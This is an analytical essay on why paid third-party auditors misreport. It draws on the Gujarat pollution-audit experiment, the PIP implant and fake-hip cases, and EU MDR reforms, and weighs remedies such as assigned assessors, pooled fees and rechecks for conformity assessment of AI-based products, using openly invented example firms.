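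Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
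- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

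The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants risked the regulator's harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which it kept for extreme cases. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but in the paper itself the fall in air pollution alone was small enough to be due to chance.

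The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Extra inspections alone did much less. A summary of the team's grant on Grantome, a research-funding database, describes the gains as modest and costly, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

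Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL reports no results for the statewide version, and the researchers warned that the effect could fade if auditors and checkers began to collude.

### What carries over to AI products

Gujarat's audit market is structured much like the market for AI assessment. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor. Gujarat also certified auditors, rotated them and threatened them with punishment. These safeguards resemble the ones AI assessors rely on, and they didn't prevent false reports.

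Measurement is less useful for assessing AI than for assessing smoke. Smoke has a legal limit, but the AI Act sets no numerical requirements for high-risk systems. Much of a notified body's work is judging whether evidence is good enough, so a second assessor may honestly disagree.

Even a test score is hard to check. If a second tester runs the invented X-ray firm's software on the same images, the result should match exactly, so the check would expose a made-up score but not a set of hand-picked easy images. Detecting those takes new images, and scores on new images vary by chance. If the true sensitivity is 90% and two honest testers each use 139 different X-rays showing a collapsed lung, their results will differ by more than 7 percentage points about one time in 20. A new test of that size couldn't reliably catch an assessor who had raised the score from 87% to 90%.

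Assessors are also less interchangeable than pollution auditors. Few bodies may be able to judge the invented robot firm's learned person detector, and choosing at random between two of them changes little. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For a medical device, an assignment could last the five years that a certificate is valid.

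The experiment offers least to the invented water firm, which needs no outside assessor.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under certificates from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. From October 2002 it filled many of them with an unapproved silicone gel. TÜV Rheinland made 13 visits between 1997 and 2010 without reporting a breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. More than 18,000 French women had their implants removed.

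The fraud appears to have been detectable, although TÜV Rheinland called it "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). Employees hid the other gel when they knew that auditors were coming, but nobody falsified the purchase records for the approved gel, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court accepted that the mismatch between purchases and production justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

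French courts took years to reach that view. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The Cour de cassation overturned the Aix decision in 2018.

The Aix court then found TÜV Rheinland liable. It awarded provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in all, and rejected the claims of another 6,205 who hadn't shown that their implants were the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold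 since 2001, although the auditors could not have spotted the mismatch before November 2004. Two more rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable for failing to make such inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

Courts in other countries disagreed. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and says that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that French criminal courts treated the company as a victim of the fraud, and that the company's job was to verify procedures, not to test products.

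The Cour de cassation upheld a finding of carelessness, not favouritism, so the PIP case is weak evidence that fees bought a certificate, and better evidence that an assessor has little to gain from looking for what a paying client has hidden.

### The invented hip

In 2012, reporters for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph went undercover to investigate competition for clients. They invented a metal-on-metal hip implant, modelled on one that had been recalled worldwide. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that they presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. They wrote in the dossier that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. The design still passed, according to the health news site Medindia. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused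 of improperly competing for device business* reports that the Telegraph also accused some bodies of advising on how to present products made elsewhere as locally manufactured.

Prescrire, a French medical journal, cited the investigation when it argued that conflicts of interest made notified bodies unfit to assess high-risk devices. That claim goes further than the evidence, because undercover reports tend to feature the worst replies and can't show how common they are. But even one lenient body mattered, because its certificate would have been valid across the EU.

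### What the MDR changed

Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the new device rules. Several provisions of the MDR address the weaknesses seen in the two cases.

| Weakness | MDR rule |
|---|---|
| PIP knew when auditors were coming | At least one unannounced audit every five years, including tests on a sample of products |
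| Nobody compared gel bought with implants made | For class III devices, a check where appropriate that quantities of materials match finished products |
| Lenient bodies stayed in business | Joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other countries help to inspect a body before designation and again later |
| Bodies advised their clients | No consultancy on devices they assess, and no staff pay that depends on the result |
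| A refused maker could quietly try elsewhere | One application at a time, and disclosure of earlier refusals |

At the minimum rate, a fraud that began just after an unannounced audit could run for almost five years before the next one. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven. The check on quantities also has a useful equivalent for software. An auditor could compare the number of X-rays that hospitals sent to the invented X-ray firm with the number in its test report, and ask what happened to the rest. But the MDR requires the check on quantities only for class III devices, and the firm hopes its device will be in class IIb.

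The rule against parallel applications does not cover requests for quotations, which were all the reporters made. The structured dialogue due in February 2027 could widen this gap, because a firm could use it to sound out several bodies and pick the most accommodating.

There is little evidence on the effect of these rules. Nobody appears to have repeated the hip investigation under the MDR, and the regular surveys of notified bodies measure time and staff, not wrong decisions. Long waits and frequent demands for missing documents suggest that the bodies no longer approve files with little scrutiny, but delays don't necessarily mean that assessments are strict.

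### Do accreditation, liability and reputation keep assessors honest?

Assessors reply that accreditation, liability and reputation already restrain them. Accreditation alone is the weakest of these, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. *Europeans are left to their own devices*, an article in the BMJ, reports that Britain's device regulator found discrepancies between notified bodies even though all were accredited to the same standard. Joint assessments are a better safeguard because inspectors from other countries have less reason to protect a local business.

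Liability is a serious threat to assessors, given the sums that French courts awarded. But the awards came more than a decade after the audits in question, and a German patient with the same implant got nothing. Liability also works best against large groups, since a ten-person AI testing company could go bankrupt before paying.

The best argument for trusting assessors is that they have a reputation to protect. A large certifier has far more to lose from a scandal than it earns from one client, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors were paid more even in Gujarat. But some clients look for an assessor known to be lenient, and hospitals, which want strict assessors, don't choose them. Private AI assurance is also a young market, where many specialists have little reputation to lose.

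### Which remedies suit a small firm?

The MDR lets a maker apply to a notified body of its choice, so assigning assessors would require a change in the law. Assigning them would spare a small firm the search and stop assessors from favouring their biggest clients. But the firm couldn't leave a slow body, and each month of waiting costs the invented X-ray firm about €69,000 in salaries. A fair scheme would assign only bodies with the right expertise and let the firm reject one.

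Pooled fees raise the question of who pays. Suppose a pool covers 20 small makers, each with one file and a turnover of €1.5 million, and two large makers, each with ten files and a turnover of €100 million. Reviewing all 40 files at €25,000 each costs €1 million.

| How the pool charges | Each small maker pays | Each large maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per file | €25,000 (1.7% of turnover) | €250,000 (0.25%) |
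| Half per file, half by turnover | €15,800 (1.1%) | €342,400 (0.34%) |
| Entirely by turnover | €6,500 (0.43%) | €434,800 (0.43%) |

The fixed fee stops the assessor from depending on a client's goodwill, provided that somebody else assigns the work, and it shifts no cost between makers. Charging by turnover would add a subsidy for small makers. It would save the invented X-ray firm €18,500, or about €3,700 a year over five years, only 2% of its yearly compliance cost. Large makers would pay 74% more and object to funding their competitors. Small makers would also have less reason to send in a complete file, so the pool should charge extra for repeated rounds of questions.

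The United States already does something similar, as the FDA charges small firms a reduced fee. The FDA also makes the decision itself, which *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts with Europe. A maker that dislikes the answer therefore can't take its application to a rival agency.

Rechecking a sample of files works only if each assessor handles enough of them. If a regulator rechecks 20% of files, an assessor that handles ten a year has an 89% chance of at least one recheck. Members of the notified bodies' association averaged about two applications for AI devices, and an assessor with two files has only a 36% chance. Regulators should therefore recheck nearly all AI files at first. They could also publish how often each assessor's findings held up, so that hospitals could judge a certificate by its issuer's record.

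An assessor's liability matters more when the maker is small, because the assessor may be the only party left with money. But assessors that fear lawsuits may charge small, unfamiliar firms more or turn them away. Insurance can cover some of what a small maker can't pay, but PIP's policy did not cover every patient. The insurer, Allianz, tried to void the contract because PIP had lied about the gel. The court refused, but limited cover to women who had received their implants in mainland France or Monaco, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

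The invented water firm can get some of the benefit of assignment without any new law by asking a water utility to choose the tester and receive the full report directly, including the failed tests. The firm would still pay, but the tester's next job would depend on what utilities think of its work.
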